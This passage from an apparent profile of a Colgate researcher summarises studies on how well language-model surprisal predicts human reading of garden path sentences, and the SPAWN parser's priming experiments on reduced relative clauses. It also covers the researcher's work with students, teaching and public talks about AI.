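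The next table gives the observed slowdown for each construction, measured on the word after the critical word and compared with a matched control sentence.

| Construction | Example | Observed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb/reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202.1 ms |
| Transitive/intransitive | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150.2 ms |
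| Object/clause | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 63.9 ms |
| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working | 57.4 ms |
| Relative clause about the farther noun | the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything | 26.9 ms |
| Relative clause about the nearer noun | the executives of the assistant who decides almost everything | No reliable effect |
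| Object relative clause | The bus driver that the kids followed | No reliable effect on this word, but slower reading one word later |

The mismatch was smaller for other sentence types, but the observed effects were still 10 times the predictions for object/clause sentences, 7 times for agreement errors and 5 times for relative clauses about the farther noun. People found the reduced relatives hardest, then the transitive/intransitive sentences, then the object/clause sentences, but the models predicted about the same difficulty for all three.

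The garden path effect varied widely from sentence to sentence. For transitive/intransitive sentences, it ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds. To see how much of this variation a model could explain, Huang and colleagues compared the results from one half of the participants with those from the other. Surprisal did best on the object/clause sentences, where it accounted for slightly more than half of the explainable variation.

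The size of the gap depends partly on the statistical analysis. When the researchers analyzed the logarithm of reading time, which reduces the influence of very long pauses, the observed effects fell by almost half. They were still between 3 and 27 times as large as predicted.

Agreement errors such as "The doctors stops" should be very improbable, but they slowed readers much less than two of the three types of garden path sentence, which are grammatical. One explanation is that readers try to find a new structure for a garden path sentence, whereas no new structure would fix an agreement error. Another is that they dismiss the error as a typo.

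However, readers who try to reinterpret the sentence often fail. Readers answered correctly only 44% of the time when a question such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" tested whether they had understood a reduced relative clause. The long reading times therefore cannot simply be the time it takes to reach the right interpretation.

The paper credits Prasad with formal analysis, methodology, software, validation, visualization, and reviewing and editing the text. It credits Dillon and Linzen with conceiving the project and writing the original draft.

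### Whether the models' probabilities differ from people's

These results could count against the language models rather than surprisal theory. Surprisal depends on what readers expect, and the predictions of a model trained on huge amounts of text may differ from those expectations. Huang and colleagues accepted this as one possible explanation. They pointed to a 2022 study in which Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen gave more weight to a model's predictions about syntax. The predicted garden path effects came closer to the human ones but remained far too small.

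Timkey, Huang and colleagues tested the objection more directly in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty in language comprehension*, published in PNAS in August 2026. They tracked the eyes of people reading the benchmark's sentences and analyzed data from 368 readers. Self-paced reading hides earlier words and records one reading time per word, so it mixes several stages of reading. Eye tracking shows whether a reader moved on from a difficult word or went back.

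According to the paper's statement of contributions, Prasad helped design the research and write the paper, and William Timkey and Byung-Doh Oh analyzed the data. Colgate was one of the four universities that collected the data.

Timkey and colleagues used four measures. Suppose a reader reaches "deserves" in "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation":

- **Forward reading time** is the time spent on "deserves" before the eyes move on to a later word. It leaves out cases where the reader goes back.
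- **Regressions out** is the share of cases in which the eyes leave "deserves" for an earlier word after first looking at it.
- **Regressive gaze duration** is the time spent on "deserves" before the eyes go back.
- **Regressive go-past time** adds the time spent rereading, up to the moment when the eyes first pass "deserves".

The researchers obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models that ranged from small LSTMs to transformers with 12 billion parameters. Some models represented syntactic structure explicitly or randomly dropped part of the context. As before, the researchers used filler sentences to fit the relationship between surprisal and reading, then applied it to the difficult sentences.

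The table averages the garden path effects over the three ambiguities that van Schijndel and Linzen had studied. Where the paper gives separate results for two words, the table uses those for the disambiguating word.

| Measure | Observed effect | Prediction from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms longer | 12 ms (GPT-2, the closest) |
| Regressions out | 92% more frequent | 8% (largest prediction) |
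| Regressive gaze duration | 51 ms longer | 6 ms (largest prediction) |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms longer | 29 ms (largest prediction) |

Predictions based on surprisal were therefore close to the observed effects when readers kept moving forward, but far too small when they went back to earlier words. On the following word, the observed effect on go-past time rose to 584 milliseconds, while the largest prediction was still 29 milliseconds.

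The models' probabilities predicted forward reading well, which they should not have done if they were badly wrong for the disambiguating words. This weakens the objection about those probabilities, but the argument has a gap because forward reading time comes only from the occasions when people did not go back. On those occasions, people may already have had the right structure in mind or may not have noticed a problem.

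The size of the missing effect is harder to explain. Even with a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, the ambiguous and unambiguous versions would have to differ by about 34 bits to reach the low end of the observed effect on go-past time at the following word. The highest surprisal that the model behind this estimate gave any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits.

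Timkey and colleagues also tested several other ways to defend surprisal theory:

- **A different relationship between surprisal and time.** Hoover and colleagues had proposed that difficulty rises faster than surprisal. But when GPT-2 gave words a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, the average go-past time on the following word was 802 milliseconds in filler sentences and 1,840 in garden path sentences. No rule that depends only on surprisal can produce both numbers.
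- **Imperfect memory.** Futrell, Gibson and Levy had proposed that readers base their predictions on an incomplete memory of the context. Models with this kind of forgetting did not do noticeably better. Huang and colleagues had expected as much, because a reader who misremembers the context might imagine the missing comma and find the sentence easier.
- **Better language models.** Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden path effects, which made the mismatch worse.

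These tests do not rule out the theory. Oh and Linzen, who co-wrote the eye-tracking study, argued in another 2026 article that researchers should make language models "less superhuman" if they want to model human prediction. The fit to forward reading was also imperfect. For reduced relative clauses, the effect on the word after the disambiguating one was 33 milliseconds, three times the 11 that GPT-2 predicted. The average effect of 17 milliseconds was uncertain, with a 95% credible interval of 6 to 27. The data were too noisy to show whether surprisal explains differences between individual sentences in forward reading.

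Timkey and colleagues favor a theory that combines prediction with a separate process for dealing with errors. Surprisal might measure only the effort of recognizing a word, or also the effort of fitting it into the sentence when that goes smoothly. Going back to earlier words would then be a sign that the fitting had failed. Readers may drop unlikely analyses as they go and reach the disambiguating word with none that works. A complete model would have to predict how often this happens and how long people spend rereading when it does.

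## Research, teaching and public talks at Colgate since 2022

At Colgate, Prasad runs the Computational Language Processing (CLaP) lab. Prasad's CV lists 13 Colgate undergraduates as research students, and several have become co-authors. Some of the lab's work continues the comparison between language models and readers. The largest project, a parser called SPAWN, instead models human sentence processing using explicit theories of grammar and memory.

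### Research with undergraduates

Language models learn from far more text than any child hears, which might explain why their surprisals fit human reading poorly. Colgate students Aryaman Chobey, Oliver Smith and Anzi Wang examined this possibility with Prasad in a 2023 paper on training models with "developmentally plausible data". They wrote it for the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears.

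The students trained models on the challenge's smaller dataset of about 10 million words. They also tried a curriculum, which ordered the training sentences based on the surprisals that other models gave them. The curriculum slightly improved performance on tests of grammar. But with or without it, the models predicted human reading no better than models trained on larger and less selective datasets. Training on less text, and on text more like what a child encounters, was not enough to close the gap.

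Other student projects concern how people interpret language and how researchers collect data. Wang's thesis became a poster at the 2025 Conference on Human Sentence Processing. "Could 40% mean 10%?", a 2026 poster by Wang, Carolyn Anderson and Prasad, extends the rational speech act framework, in which listeners infer a speaker's meaning by reasoning about why the speaker chose those words.

With Omar Fargally, Prasad compared two services that recruit people for online experiments, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. According to the title of their 2024 talk, overall reading times and accuracy differed between the services, but effect sizes did not. The comparison matters for studies that need hundreds of participants, like the one on syntactic adaptation. Prasad, Emily Morgan and Jane Li have since received $18,234 from Colgate's Mind, Brain and Behavior program to study in 2025 and 2026 how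 reliable web-based experiments are. Prasad is also a co-investigator on a $499,948 National Science Foundation grant for computing equipment at Colgate.

### SPAWN and the structure of reduced relative clauses

The SPAWN parser has a separate process for failed analyses, of the kind the eye-tracking results suggested. Prasad presented an early version in the talk that won the 2023 prize. *SPAWNing Structural Priming Predictions from a Cognitively Motivated Parser* (Prasad and Linzen, 2024) describes the parser in full.

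The name stands for "Serial Parser in ACT-R With Null elements". A serial parser follows one analysis of a sentence at a time, rather than all of them at once as in surprisal theory. ACT-R is a general theory of human cognition that includes equations for how people retrieve information from memory. Earlier experiments on many tasks have fixed most of the numbers in those equations, so researchers have less freedom to adjust the parser to fit their data. Null elements are unpronounced words that a theory includes in a sentence.

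Such silent words are the subject of a long disagreement about sentences like these:

- The cat examined by the doctor was skittish.
- The cat which was examined by the doctor was skittish.

Under the Whiz-Deletion account, which Prasad and Linzen trace to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work, both sentences have the same structure, and "which was" is present but silent in the shorter one. Under William Harwood's 2018 Participial-Phase account, the shorter sentence has no hidden words, and "examined by the doctor" is a smaller kind of phrase that attaches directly to "cat".

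Both accounts allow the same sentences, so asking people which sentences are grammatical would not distinguish between them here. But they differ on which sentences share parts, and that can lead to different predictions about priming.

#### How the parser works

SPAWN's memory links each word to one or more categories, which specify what the word can combine with. "Examined" can be an active verb, which needs a subject before it and an object after it. It can also be a passive participle, which needs a phrase such as "by the doctor". The parser handles each word as follows:

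1. It retrieves the word's most active category from memory.
2. It tries to combine that category with the structure it has built so far. If they do not fit, it tries the word's other categories.
3. If no category fits, it goes back to an earlier word, discards its choices from that point on and tries again.
4. Where the grammar allows a silent word, it decides whether to insert one before reading on.

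A category's activation is the sum of several parts:

activation = base level + support from the word − inhibition + random noise

The base level is high for categories that the parser has used often or recently. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the times since each use, then:

base level = log(T₁^−0.5 + T₂^−0.5 + …)

A category that the parser used 1 second ago and 4 seconds ago has a base level of log(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41. If the uses were 4 and 16 seconds ago, the base level is log(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.29.

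A word gives each of its possible categories support equal to 1.5 times the probability of that category given the word. Suppose the parser has met "examined" ten times, nine times as an active verb and once as a passive participle. The active category gets 1.35 in support and the passive gets 0.15, a difference of 1.2. After three more sentences with the passive participle, the counts are nine and four, and the difference shrinks to about 0.58. Random noise is then more likely to make the parser choose the passive.

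Inhibition lowers the activation of categories that the parser has already discarded for this word in the current sentence. Without it, the parser could keep making the same mistake.

SPAWN needs no extra mechanism to produce priming. After each sentence, it updates its counts for the categories in the final analysis, so a structure it has just used becomes easier to retrieve. A prime can also act indirectly, by making the parser more likely to misparse the start of the next sentence and go back. Going back inhibits the usual analysis, which makes a rarer one more likely.

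#### The experiment

Prasad and Linzen gave people and SPAWN the same task. Each trial had three primes with the same structure, followed by a fragment with the same verb, such as "The thief chased". Most people continue with an object, as in "The thief chased the dog". The researchers counted how often people instead treated "chased" as the start of a reduced relative clause, as in "The thief chased by the dog escaped". The table shows the four kinds of prime and how each theory analyzes them.

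| Prime | Whiz-Deletion | Participial-Phase |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased by the boy ran away | Full clause with silent "who was" | Passive phrase |
| The dog being chased by the boy ran away | Full clause with silent "who was" | Progressive phrase |
| The dog who was chased by the boy ran away | Full clause | Full clause |
| The dog chased the boy and ran away | No relative clause | No relative clause |

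The researchers recruited 769 people online. To make sure that the participants read the primes, the researchers had them retype each one from memory without a mistake before they could continue. The participants then retyped the fragment and completed it.

There were 18 types of SPAWN model, one for each combination of two grammars, three ways of choosing which word to return to, and three amounts of training (0, 100 or 1,000 sentences). One way always returned to the first word, and the other two were more likely to return to words whose category was uncertain. Each type had 1,280 copies, which differed in their noise, retrieval speed and training sentences.

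People produced the most reduced relative clauses after reduced passive primes and the fewest after primes without a relative clause. The full and progressive primes fell in between, with no clear difference between them. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.178, so the data were about 5.6 times as probable if the two prime types had equal effects as under the alternative the researchers tested.

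None of the nine Whiz-Deletion models reproduced this pattern. They predicted more priming from "The dog being chased by the boy" than from "The dog who was chased by the boy", because only the progressive prime shares a silent "who" with the reduced passive clause. The priming effects they predicted after reduced passive primes were also generally too small. Treating the silent "who was" as one element instead of two made almost no difference.

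Several Participial-Phase models reproduced the pattern, and those that always returned to the first word came closest to the size of the human effects. In these models, a full relative clause can prime a reduced one even though the noun has a different category in each. After several primes like "The dog who was chased by the boy", the parser is more likely to predict a full clause after "thief". "Chased" does not fit that prediction, so the parser has to go back, which gives it another chance to choose the reduced clause.

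Prasad and Linzen describe this as priming without shared categories. However, the worked examples in their appendix give the verb the same passive category in all three kinds of relative clause, which differ in what the noun combines with. Repeated use of the passive verb could therefore contribute to the priming, along with the extra reanalysis.

#### How far the result goes

Prasad and Linzen's analysis excluded the 77% of participants who never produced a reduced relative clause. This was reasonable for comparing primes, because someone who never produces the structure cannot show which prime encourages it. But it leaves a conclusion based on fewer than 180 people, who may differ from those excluded. The researchers applied the same rule to the models, which excluded a median of 67% of the copies of each type.

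The successful models were also trained on very little English. Only about 1% of the training sentences contained a reduced passive relative clause, so many of the models trained on 100 sentences received no examples of one. Models trained on 1,000 sentences produced the structure too rarely to match people. Prasad and Linzen point out that earlier models of adaptation also assumed that people start an experiment with weak expectations. Still, an adult has read far more than 1,000 sentences, and SPAWN does not explain why their expectations would still be weak.

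The study tests each theory of grammar together with SPAWN's assumptions about memory and reanalysis. A supporter of Whiz-Deletion could therefore accept the data and fault the parser rather than the theory. Prasad and Linzen limit their conclusion to the theory as they implemented it. They also acknowledge that some of the parser's mechanisms are implausible. For example, SPAWN keeps a record of every category it discards, and they had to force it to end each fragment with one of the two analyses they were counting.

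Reading times would be a harder test of SPAWN. ACT-R assigns a time in milliseconds to each retrieval, so SPAWN can in principle predict how long a reader spends on a word and how long rereading takes. Prasad and Linzen suggest testing revised versions on the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark, where surprisal had failed.

### Priming without a shared representation

Cross-structural priming occurs when a sentence with one structure makes a different structure more likely. Researchers often conclude from it that the mind represents the two structures partly alike. In March 2026 Prasad, Aniello De Santo and Shota Momma questioned that conclusion in a poster titled "The importance of neutral baselines: Cross-structural priming ≠ Shared representation".

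A neutral baseline helps distinguish priming from suppression. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people complete 10% of fragments with a reduced relative clause after unrelated sentences, 10% after full relative clauses and 2% after active sentences. Reduced clauses are then five times as common after full clauses as after active sentences, so without the unrelated sentences, full clauses would seem to prime reduced ones. The baseline shows that the active sentences suppressed reduced clauses instead.

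In the SPAWN experiment, the control prime "The dog chased the boy and ran away" uses "chased" as an active verb, which is the main competitor to the relative clause reading of "The thief chased". Three such primes in a row could easily discourage relative clauses, so the low rate of relative clauses after them is weak evidence that full and progressive clauses encouraged reduced ones. The case against Whiz-Deletion is less affected because it depends mainly on comparing full clauses with progressive ones.

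Some of Prasad's earlier work had better baselines. The 2019 study measured each language model's surprisal before and after adaptation, and the 2021 reading experiment included a group that had read only unrelated sentences. Researchers can use a good baseline to establish that one structure primes another, but not to explain why. The cause might be repeated vocabulary, as Kodner and Gupta argued about the 2019 study, or additional reanalysis, as in SPAWN.

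Momma, Prasad and De Santo also presented a companion poster, "Not all nothings are represented alike" (listed in the University of Maryland's *UMD at HSP at MIT*, 2026). According to its subtitle, the evidence comes from priming between English constructions with a silent complementizer. A complementizer is a word such as "that" when it introduces a clause, and English speakers can leave it out in constructions such as "the book my cousin liked" and "I think the cat is skittish". The title indicates that people do not represent all such omissions the same way. If so, a theory that places a silent word in two constructions needs evidence that it is the same word in both.

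### Teaching and the "NLP scholar"

At Colgate, Prasad taught natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Prasad's other courses there include introductory computing, data structures and algorithms, applied machine learning, and "Truth Through the Science Looking Glass". The predecessor to the last of these was "Playing with Data: an Experimenter's Guide to Hypotheses, Evidence and the Truth", which Prasad taught at Johns Hopkins in 2021.

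Forrest Davis, who also works on language models, joined Colgate's computer science department in 2023. The following year, Prasad and Davis (2024), in *Training an NLP Scholar at a Small Liberal Arts College*, proposed a course for a different kind of student from the one many technical courses have in mind. They distinguish two goals:

- An NLP engineer can design, build and apply language technology for many tasks.
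- An NLP scholar can ask and refine questions about language technology and its relation to society, answer them, and explain the answers to a wide audience.

For instance, an engineer might build a chatbot for a library. A scholar might ask whether the chatbot serves speakers of different dialects equally well, design a test and explain the results to the librarians. Prasad and Davis think engineers should also think critically and scholars should also be able to build systems. They argue that courses can balance these skills differently, and that the strengths of small liberal arts colleges and their students make them better suited to training scholars.

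The proposal uses backward design, in which a teacher plans a course by first deciding what students should be able to do at the end. The teacher then decides what work would demonstrate those abilities and plans lessons to prepare students for it. Prasad and Davis start with the skills an NLP scholar needs and derive the parts of the course from them. They presented the paper in August 2024 at a workshop on teaching NLP.

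### Public discussion of AI

Prasad discussed AI publicly mostly in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. That month Prasad took part in a panel on ChatGPT at a retreat for Colgate's core curriculum, discussed AI with the university's trustees and appeared on the season finale of *13*, Colgate's podcast.

The other guests on the podcast were Noah Apthorpe and Nick Diana, both computer scientists at Colgate. Colgate University's *AI Roundtable on 13 Podcast* (2023) lists the topics as the history of AI, the power and limits of current systems, and "what, if anything, we should fear" about the technology. Colgate University's *Next Up on 13* describes the episode as explaining where AI stands and what people might expect from it.

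In February 2024 Prasad moderated "The Promises and Pitfalls of Large Language Models for Science and Society", a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither Prasad's website and CV nor Colgate's descriptions of the podcast include Prasad's views on AI risk or governance. In the 2021 version of the study of human explanations, Prasad and colleagues wrote more generally that it is important for people's expectations of language models to match what the models do, because the models play a growing part in people's lives.

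Most of Prasad's invited talks have been for other researchers and about methods. In September 2023, Prasad gave a keynote on generating and testing quantitative predictions at a summer school in Potsdam, and the next month gave a talk at Cornell on using computational models to compare theories. In March 2025, Prasad spoke about deriving predictions for human behavior from language models in an online series run by the Society for Human Sentence Processing. A talk at the University at Buffalo that April, "Iterative computational modeling as a tool for theory building", presented modeling as a way to develop theories as well as test them.
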